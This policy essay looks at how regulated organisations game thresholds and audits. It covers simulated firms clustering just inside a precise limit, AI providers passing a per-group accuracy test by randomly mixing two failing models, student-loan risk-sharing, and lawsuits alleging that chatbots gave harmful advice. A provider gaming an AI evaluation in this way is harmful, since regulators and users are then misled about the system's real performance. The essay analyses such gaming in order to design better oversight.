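Some governments want to publish rules as computer code, so that companies can check automatically whether they comply. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) asks whether this also makes it easier for companies to stay just inside the limit.

The simulation has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods, with 30 runs for each kind of regulation. Each firm's conduct has a risk score, and the legal limit starts at 0.58. Firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and they copy profitable competitors. The main measure of clustering is the share of firms whose risk scores are within the limit by 0.045 or less.

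| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) | Firms over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague limit, never updated | 36.7% | 0.175 | 22.3% |
| Precise limit, never updated | 41.1% | 0.202 | 27.1% |
| Precise limit, ordinary updates | 40.9% | 0.194 | 22.4% |
| Precise limit, anti-gaming updates | 38.0% | 0.177 | 21.1% |

Making the limit precise increased both clustering and harm, and made the clustering easier to see. In the regulator's data, the share of firms just inside the limit rose by 12 percentage points, from 28.1% to 40.3%, while the true share rose by only about four. A regulator that relied on its data would have overestimated how much firms had changed their behaviour.

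Under ordinary updates, the regulator changes the limit and the audit rate when it sees more harm or clustering. This reduced harm by about 4%, but many firms moved to the new limit. Clustering fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 0.3, so the simulation does not show that ordinary updates reduce clustering.

The anti-gaming version randomises audits near the limit and allows intervention against a firm inside the limit if a noisy, partly delayed measure of harm looks bad. The expected number of audits does not increase. Compared with the fixed, precise limit, harm fell by 12% and clustering by 3.2 percentage points. Firms still chose strategies at or over the edge of the law 80% of the time, down from 87%.

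He also removed the features one at a time, in a smaller set of 12 runs. Without the randomised audits, harm was 0.179, barely above the 0.177 with both features. Without the check on harm, it was 0.197. With neither feature but a third more audits, it was 0.196. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from checking harm directly, as the city did in the lift example by surveying building managers. But the check can only work if the regulator can observe harm reasonably well, and a regulator that can do so might have less need for a limit on conduct.

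The anti-gaming version led to about as much harm as the vague limit, so in this model it mostly undid the added harm from making the limit precise. This result is a poor argument for vague rules, because the simulation leaves out courts and legal advice, where vagueness is expensive.

He chose the costs and harms of each strategy instead of estimating them from any industry. Ordinary compliance costs a firm 0.145 and causes harm of 0.06, while an aggressive strategy near the limit costs 0.042 and causes harm of 0.165. With those numbers, firms that adopt the aggressive strategy are bound to profit and cause more harm. The clustering result also depends on how wide a band counts as close to the limit. With a band of 0.080 instead of 0.045, the anti-gaming version no longer reduced clustering.

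Colleges' default rates in the 1990s did not cluster this way, apparently because colleges could not control them precisely. The firms in He's simulation control their own conduct, as an AI developer largely controls how much computing it uses to train a model. The simulation is therefore a better guide to compute thresholds than to outcomes that depend on thousands of other people.

### Requirements that a coin toss can defeat

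Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which requirements a regulator can enforce if it sees only a service's outputs. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its service performs in tests. The provider knows how good its service is and enters if it expects the licence to be worth more than the fee. The regulator wants every provider that meets the requirement to enter and every other provider to stay out.

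They prove that the regulator can achieve this only if the patterns of test results that break the requirement form a credal set. A credal set is a collection of probability distributions that contains its own boundary and every blend of its members. So if two services fail the requirement, a service that chooses between them at random must fail too.

Requirements about the worst-served group do not meet this condition. Suppose a service must be more than 70% accurate for each of two user groups of equal size.

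| Service | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | More than 70% for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | No |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | No |
| A coin toss between A and B for each user | 75% | 75% | Yes |

The provider has passed by tossing a coin between models A and B, without improving either. The regulator cannot fix this by redesigning the licence. Suppose the fee is $100. To keep out providers that offer only A or only B, the regulator must make the licence worth no more than $100 on average to each of them. The coin-toss service gets A's results half the time and B's results the other half, so the licence is worth no more than $100 on average to its provider either. But this service meets the requirement, so the regulator was supposed to make entry worthwhile for its provider.

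A checklist has the same weakness, because a provider can combine a model that fails one item with a model that fails another. Singh and colleagues also simulated a regulator that checked a service against three banned patterns separately. A provider that blended the three in equal parts matched none of them and received a profitable licence.

Whether the coin toss is evasion depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to give each group accurate answers on average, the worse-served group is better off, because its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. If the rule is meant to make providers build a model that works for everyone, nothing has improved. The regulator would have to choose between these purposes, since the choice can't be made mathematically.

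Singh and colleagues offer two solutions, each with a drawback. One is for the regulator to ban every blend of failing services, as well as the failing services themselves. In the example, one possible service is 100% accurate for group 1 and 70% accurate for group 2, and another is the reverse. Both fail, and a coin toss between them is 85% accurate for each group, so the wider ban covers everything with an average accuracy of 85% or less. It would exclude an honest provider whose single model is 80% accurate for both groups.

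The other way is to replace the worst-group requirement with a weighted average of the groups' accuracy. Choosing between two models by coin toss cannot raise this average above the better model's. But if the regulator weights both groups equally and requires an average above 75%, a model with 95% accuracy for one group and 60% for the other passes with 77.5%. Giving more weight to the group that usually fares worse would help that group but risk neglecting the other.

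The problem arises partly because the regulator sees only outputs. If it could see which model had answered each user, it could test A and B separately and fail both. That would require access to the provider's internal records and a rule that each model must pass on its own.

In the same model, a test with a known error rate can attract bad providers. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million, the fee is $100,000, and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad services. A bad provider expects to earn $500,000 before the fee, so it applies. To keep it out, the regulator must cut the error rate to 1% or raise the fee to $500,000. A stricter test will reject more good services unless it also uses more data, and a higher fee is hardest on small companies. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regulation may strengthen the largest firms.

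### What the regulator has to see

All three studies use imaginary companies, so none shows how often real ones behave this way. They also differ in how they assume companies behave. In Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, the company follows a fixed plan and has no profits to consider. In He's study, firms learn from experience, while providers in the licensing model correctly calculate their expected profit before they enter. A weakness that appears under only one of these assumptions may not matter much in practice. But exploiting a published schedule takes very little skill, and the air monitors show that people do it.

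The studies' assumptions also favor the regulator, especially in the audit benchmark, where the auditor knows the true figure exactly. A real auditor would usually have to estimate it from a sample, which adds a second source of random error. If the auditor's sample were as large as the company's, the limit would be about 1.4 times as wide. With 500 cases each, it would be 0.062 instead of 0.044, and the five-point exaggeration would pass. Catching it would require at least 769 cases in each sample. A minimum sample rule therefore has to cover the auditor's sample as well as the company's.

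To draw that sample, the auditor needs the underlying cases and, as with job placement rates, a complete list of them. Otherwise the company can choose the evidence after the auditor arrives, and keeping the schedule secret doesn't help. Burnat and Davidson cite their own earlier research on X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, which found that the platforms' limits on automated data access created blind spots for outside checks.

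### Random audits in practice

Governments have used random audits for years in other fields. Brazil used a monthly draw to choose which smaller municipalities would have their federal funds audited. It held the draw together with the national lottery, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises policy trials. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely.

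*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that had random safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The number and cost of injuries fell after an inspection, and the Department of Labor's summary of the study reports no evidence of lower employment.

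*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results from a field experiment in India. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more. The regulator normally concentrated on plants it expected to be dirty, some of which might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though it had poor information about the plants.

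The Indian result is a reason not to rely on random audits alone. A regulator could direct most of its audits to where it expects trouble and assign the rest at random. The random audits would reach companies that had learned how to look safe, and would show the regulator problems it had not suspected.

None of these studies compares secret audits with announced ones. In Brazil and California, random selection helped researchers measure the effect of an audit, but the companies and towns that weren't selected might have behaved much the same if the list of audit targets had been published. The US Food and Drug Administration had a chance to make this comparison. It used to give foreign factories advance notice of inspections, tried unannounced visits in India and China, and said in May 2025 that it would expand them. GAO had earlier urged the agency to plan its pilot so that it could measure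 what unannounced visits added. A regulator starting to audit AI companies could make the comparison from the beginning, by choosing at random which companies get notice and comparing what its auditors find in each group.

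## Penalties that grow with harm: loan risk-sharing and AI liability

Audits can show whether a company reported its results honestly, but they do not change the consequences of missing a pass mark. Instead of setting a pass mark, a government can charge an organisation for part of the harm, so that it pays more with each additional unpaid loan or injury. The US House of Representatives approved such a charge for colleges in May 2025, and courts in effect impose one on an AI company when they order it to pay damages.

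### The House plan for unpaid loans

The plan, known as risk-sharing, was in the House version of the 2025 budget law, which passed by 215 votes to 214. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Higher Education Act in FY2025 Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025) sets out the formula. From 2028–29, a college would have made a payment every year for each cohort of former students:

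payment = non-repayment balance × reimbursement percentage

The non-repayment balance was the sum of the payments that borrowers missed that year, the interest that the government waived for people on the new income-driven plan, and any debt it forgave, with exceptions such as death and disability. For graduates, the percentage depended on what they earned and what they had paid:

reimbursement percentage = 1 − (median value-added earnings ÷ median total price)

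For undergraduate programmes, value-added earnings meant pay above a threshold of 150% of the poverty line, or $23,475 for a single person in 2025. Suppose the median graduate of a certificate programme earns $35,475, which is $12,000 above the threshold, and paid $15,000 for the course. The percentage is 1 − 12/15, or 20%, so if the cohort's balance is $100,000, the college pays $20,000. It would pay nothing if it had charged $12,000, and the full $100,000 if its median graduate earned less than $23,475. The formula therefore rewarded colleges for cutting prices, which neither the default rate nor the earnings test does directly.

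Undergraduates who dropped out formed a single cohort at each college, and the college's payment for them was their unpaid balance multiplied by its non-completion rate. McCann, Matsudaira and Caldwell (2025), in *House Republicans' Proposed Overhaul of Student Aid*, point out that this counts dropping out twice. If every dropout leaves the same unpaid debt, a rise in the dropout rate from 20% to 40% doubles both the balance and the percentage, so the payment quadruples.

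Colleges would have kept paying for a cohort until its loans were repaid or forgiven, which could take 30 years. New America's *Risk-Sharing for Higher Education* (2025) correctly objects that a borrower's repayments decades later are weak evidence about the college. But a charge that lasts as long as the loan also means the college is charged for missed payments no matter how late they occur.

### Which loans counted

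Only loans made from July 2027 would have counted, according to Kiowa County Press' *What to know about the U.S. House GOP's student loan overhaul*, and a loan would have stopped counting once it was in default. McCann and colleagues explain that a borrower who never paid anything would have added to the college's bill for only nine months.

Suppose one borrower owes $300 a month, never pays and defaults after nine months, adding $2,700 to the balance. Another makes every payment on an income-driven plan, but the payments don't cover the interest, and the government waives $100 a month for ten years, adding $12,000. If the college must pay 20% of these amounts, it owes $540 for the borrower who defaulted and $2,400 for the one who paid on time.

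This plan would have given colleges a reason to prefer early defaults, provided that their default rates stayed within the existing limits, whereas the cohort default rate gives them a reason to delay defaults. NPR's *Should colleges share the risk of student loan debt?* (2025) quotes Preston Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), who suggested that including defaulted loans would have made the penalties too large for lawmakers to accept. Dominique Baker, a researcher at the University of Delaware, feared that colleges would steer students away from affordable repayment plans. Her fear is credible because default consultants pushed forbearance.

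Forbearance might have helped colleges here too by reducing the missed payments that the formula counted. The bill would have limited this by barring discretionary forbearance of more than nine months, according to a summary by the House Committee on Education and the Workforce.

### Who would have paid

The Congressional Budget Office estimated from an April draft of the bill that colleges would pay $5.3 billion by 2034 and that the plan would cut federal student lending by about a fifth, partly because some colleges would stop offering loans or close programmes. Blagg (2025), in *The Congressional Risk-Sharing Proposal Creates New Incentives and Uncertainty for Postsecondary Institutions*, notes that payments would have started small and grown as each year's cohort was added.

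The government would have passed the money on to colleges that kept prices low and served low-income students well. As a result, many colleges would have had a net gain. The Cato Institute estimated how many would gain under a nearly identical bill from 2024.

| Type of college | Share that would gain money |
|---|---|
| Community colleges | More than 75% |
| Public four-year colleges | 41% |
| For-profit four-year colleges | 12% |
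| Private nonprofit four-year colleges | 5% |

Cooper calculated that the three largest bills would go to two for-profit schools, Strayer University and the University of Phoenix, and to the University of Southern California, whose graduate students borrowed $533 million in 2019–20.

The House committee estimated that colleges would owe between less than $100 and more than $97 million. The colleges' association ACE found that 98% of about 3,750 colleges would owe something, according to Higher Ed Dive, and its president told Inside Higher Ed that the plan was "not a very discriminating tool". This objection is weak because a proportional charge distinguishes between colleges by how much they pay. ACE's better argument was that 91% of the colleges where at least 70% of students receive Pell Grants would lose money overall.

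None of these estimates was reliable. The committee's figures gave a median payment of about $153,000, while ACE's model gave $292,000, and the formula required prices for individual programmes, which nobody had collected.

### Why Congress chose the earnings test

The Senate replaced risk-sharing with the earnings test, which Congress enacted. The Senate does not appear to have given an official reason, but the earnings test was much easier to run. New America estimated that risk-sharing would have required calculations for more than 340,000 cohorts a year. *How Senate Republicans Want to Hold Colleges Accountable* (Blake, 2025) reported that college lobbyists also preferred the earnings test. Matsudaira, a critic of the House plan, called the Senate's version "serious and sensible" because low earnings are more closely connected with repayment trouble than any other factor.

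This simpler test created a new cliff at the threshold. AEI's *The Senate's Higher Education Reforms Are Strong (But Could Be Stronger)* (2025) objected that a programme whose graduates earn one dollar more than the benchmark faces no penalty, however much they borrowed. Beth Akers, writing for AEI in April 2026, would keep the earnings test as a minimum and add a measure of whether graduates can repay the cost of their education within, say, ten years.

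Two senators have proposed a bill that combines a fee with a minimum repayment rate. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Shaheen Renew Push to Curb Mounting Student Debt* (2026), colleges would pay a fee on loans that their students are not repaying, and the fee would be lower when unemployment is high. A college where fewer than 15% of students begin repaying within three years would lose federal aid.

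### Two colleges near a line

Suppose two colleges have 1,000 borrowers each. Under the cliff penalty, a college loses $10 million in aid if its default rate reaches 30%, while under the per-default charge, every college pays $2,000 for each default, whenever it happens.

| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 301 (30.1%) | 299 (29.9%) |
| Penalty under the cliff | $10 million | Nothing |
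| Penalty under the charge | $602,000 | $598,000 |
| Gain from two fewer defaults under the cliff | $10 million | Nothing |
| Gain from two fewer defaults under the charge | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Under the cliff, college A would be willing to spend millions to keep two borrowers out of the count, and college B would have no reason to help anyone. The charge gives both colleges the same modest reason to prevent any default they can prevent for less than $2,000. It also means that two unlucky defaults cost a college $4,000 instead of its income.

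But the charge also gives every college an incentive to evade it. If only defaults in the first three years counted, even a college with very few defaults would save money by hiring a consultant who could push a default past that date for $500. Without a cutoff, colleges would still gain from delaying defaults. At 5% interest, a $2,000 charge due in five years costs about $1,570 today, and a college that closes in the meantime may never pay it. Brookings' *A risk sharing proposal for student loans* would base the charge on how much students had repaid after five years, so a borrower who had only postponed payments would count against the college.

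The charge also gives colleges a reason to turn away risky students. If a college earns a surplus of $500 per student, an applicant with a 10% chance of default brings an expected charge of $200, so the college still gains $300. An applicant with a 30% chance brings an expected charge of $600, so the college loses $100 on average by admitting such students, although seven in ten of them would not default. Under a cliff, mainly colleges near the threshold have this motive. The House plan's grants for serving low-income students would have offset it at some colleges.

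Under the House plan, a college could also have halved its bill for any cohort by agreeing to make no more federal loans in that programme for at least ten years. New America notes that the programme could have kept its Pell Grants. The plan still included an all-or-nothing penalty, since a college that left a bill unpaid for two years would have lost all federal aid for at least ten years.

### Liability for harm from AI

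No AI law yet uses a formula to charge developers for the harm they cause. Liability comes closest, because a company that injures ten people should expect to pay roughly ten times as much as a company that injures one person in the same way.

Liability needs no official metric, so nobody has to decide in advance which events count. If one person died after following a chatbot's advice, California's SB 53 would not normally require a report, but the family could still sue.

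To win a negligence claim in the United States, the family must generally prove that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Under product liability law, they must prove that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have had to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters.

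A state can sue on broader grounds. Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI combined claims of negligence, product liability, and unfair and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing (Associated Press, in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

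These are allegations. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

In many states, an attorney general can win penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that it injured a particular person. That makes the case easier to prove, but the penalty depends more on the number of violations than on the amount of harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and that some want limits on developing self-improving models. Such orders would regulate OpenAI's conduct rather than its results.

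### Proving the cause

Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide. The company answered that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which brings back a threshold cliff. Suppose 100 in every million people suffer a certain injury anyway, and a chatbot raises the rate among its users to 190 per million. The chatbot caused 90 of those 190 injuries, or 47%. If the injured users have only these statistics, none can show that the chatbot was the more likely cause, and the company pays nothing. If the rate were 210 per million, the chatbot would have caused 52% of the injuries, and the company could have to pay all 210 people, including the 100 it did not harm.

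Individual evidence can avoid this problem. Florida's complaint cites chat logs connected to a shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. But the company usually holds the fullest logs, as Corinthian held its placement files, and a claimant needs a court's help to get them. Liability can also discourage a company from studying its own product, because research that finds a danger helps claimants prove the company knew about it.

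The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that this is likely.

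### Time limits and settlements

A time limit on claims acts as a measurement window, but it is harder to wait out than the one for student loans. In California, people generally have two years to sue over an injury. The period can start later if they could not reasonably have known the cause, and it usually pauses while the injured person is a minor. The EU directive allows three years from when the claimant learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. It ends most claims ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

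Liability can therefore reach harm that an annual audit would miss, but the result comes late. Florida sued 14 months after the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the October suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. A verdict several years from now will be even weaker evidence about the chatbot in use then.

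Settlements affect which cases the public learns about. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. Suppose a company faces ten strong claims and ten weak ones. It settles the strong ones privately for $2 million each and wins eight of the weak ones in court. The public record shows two defeats in ten trials but omits the $20 million in settlements. Private settlements therefore distort the public evidence of harm more than the company's incentive to prevent it, as long as claimants can afford to hold out for a fair amount. Some claims never reach court because a company's terms of use may require private arbitration.

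States usually settle in public. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state, but it did not bind Meta's competitors.

### Insurance

An insured company pays a premium, and the insurer pays for the harm. Suppose a company's product causes $10 million of harm a year, and a safety measure costing $3 million would halve that. Without insurance, the company saves $2 million by adopting the measure. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the company would spend $3 million and save nothing, so it has no financial reason to adopt the measure. If the insurer inspects the product and cuts the premium by $5 million once the measure is in place, the company again saves $2 million.

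The insurer then becomes a kind of regulator and faces the same measurement problems. If it bases premiums on the number of past claims, a company can pay small claims itself to keep its record clean. If it relies on safety tests, the company can report only its best result. But an insurer loses its own money when a company deceives it, so it has a stronger reason to check than an agency that depends on complaints.

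Many insurers would prefer not to take the risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general business policies. A company without cover has a strong financial reason to prevent harm it could afford to pay for, but if the harm is larger, its victims may go unpaid.

### Harm that liability misses

Once the damage a company causes exceeds what the company is worth, further harm adds nothing to its losses. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose no more than its $5 billion. It would not spend $20 million a year to remove the danger, even though doing so would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the law required $50 billion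 of insurance, a fair premium would be $50 million a year, and the safety measure would pay for itself through a lower premium if the insurer could verify it. Insurers would probably not offer that much cover. US law requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident.

The problem also arises without a catastrophe. The college chain Corinthian had already closed and filed for bankruptcy by the time a court ruled against it.

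Liability also works poorly when harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. If a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a million people $20 each, hardly any will sue individually, though some might bring a class action or a state might sue. If criminals use an AI model to write a fraudulent email, the victim may never learn which model they used.

Like a charge on unpaid loans, liability gives companies a reason to avoid risky customers. Common Sense Media, a group that monitors children's media, has urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product. This restriction would reduce OpenAI's liability. It would also reduce harm if teenagers stopped using chatbots or switched to safer ones, but it would increase harm if they switched to a chatbot with weaker protections.
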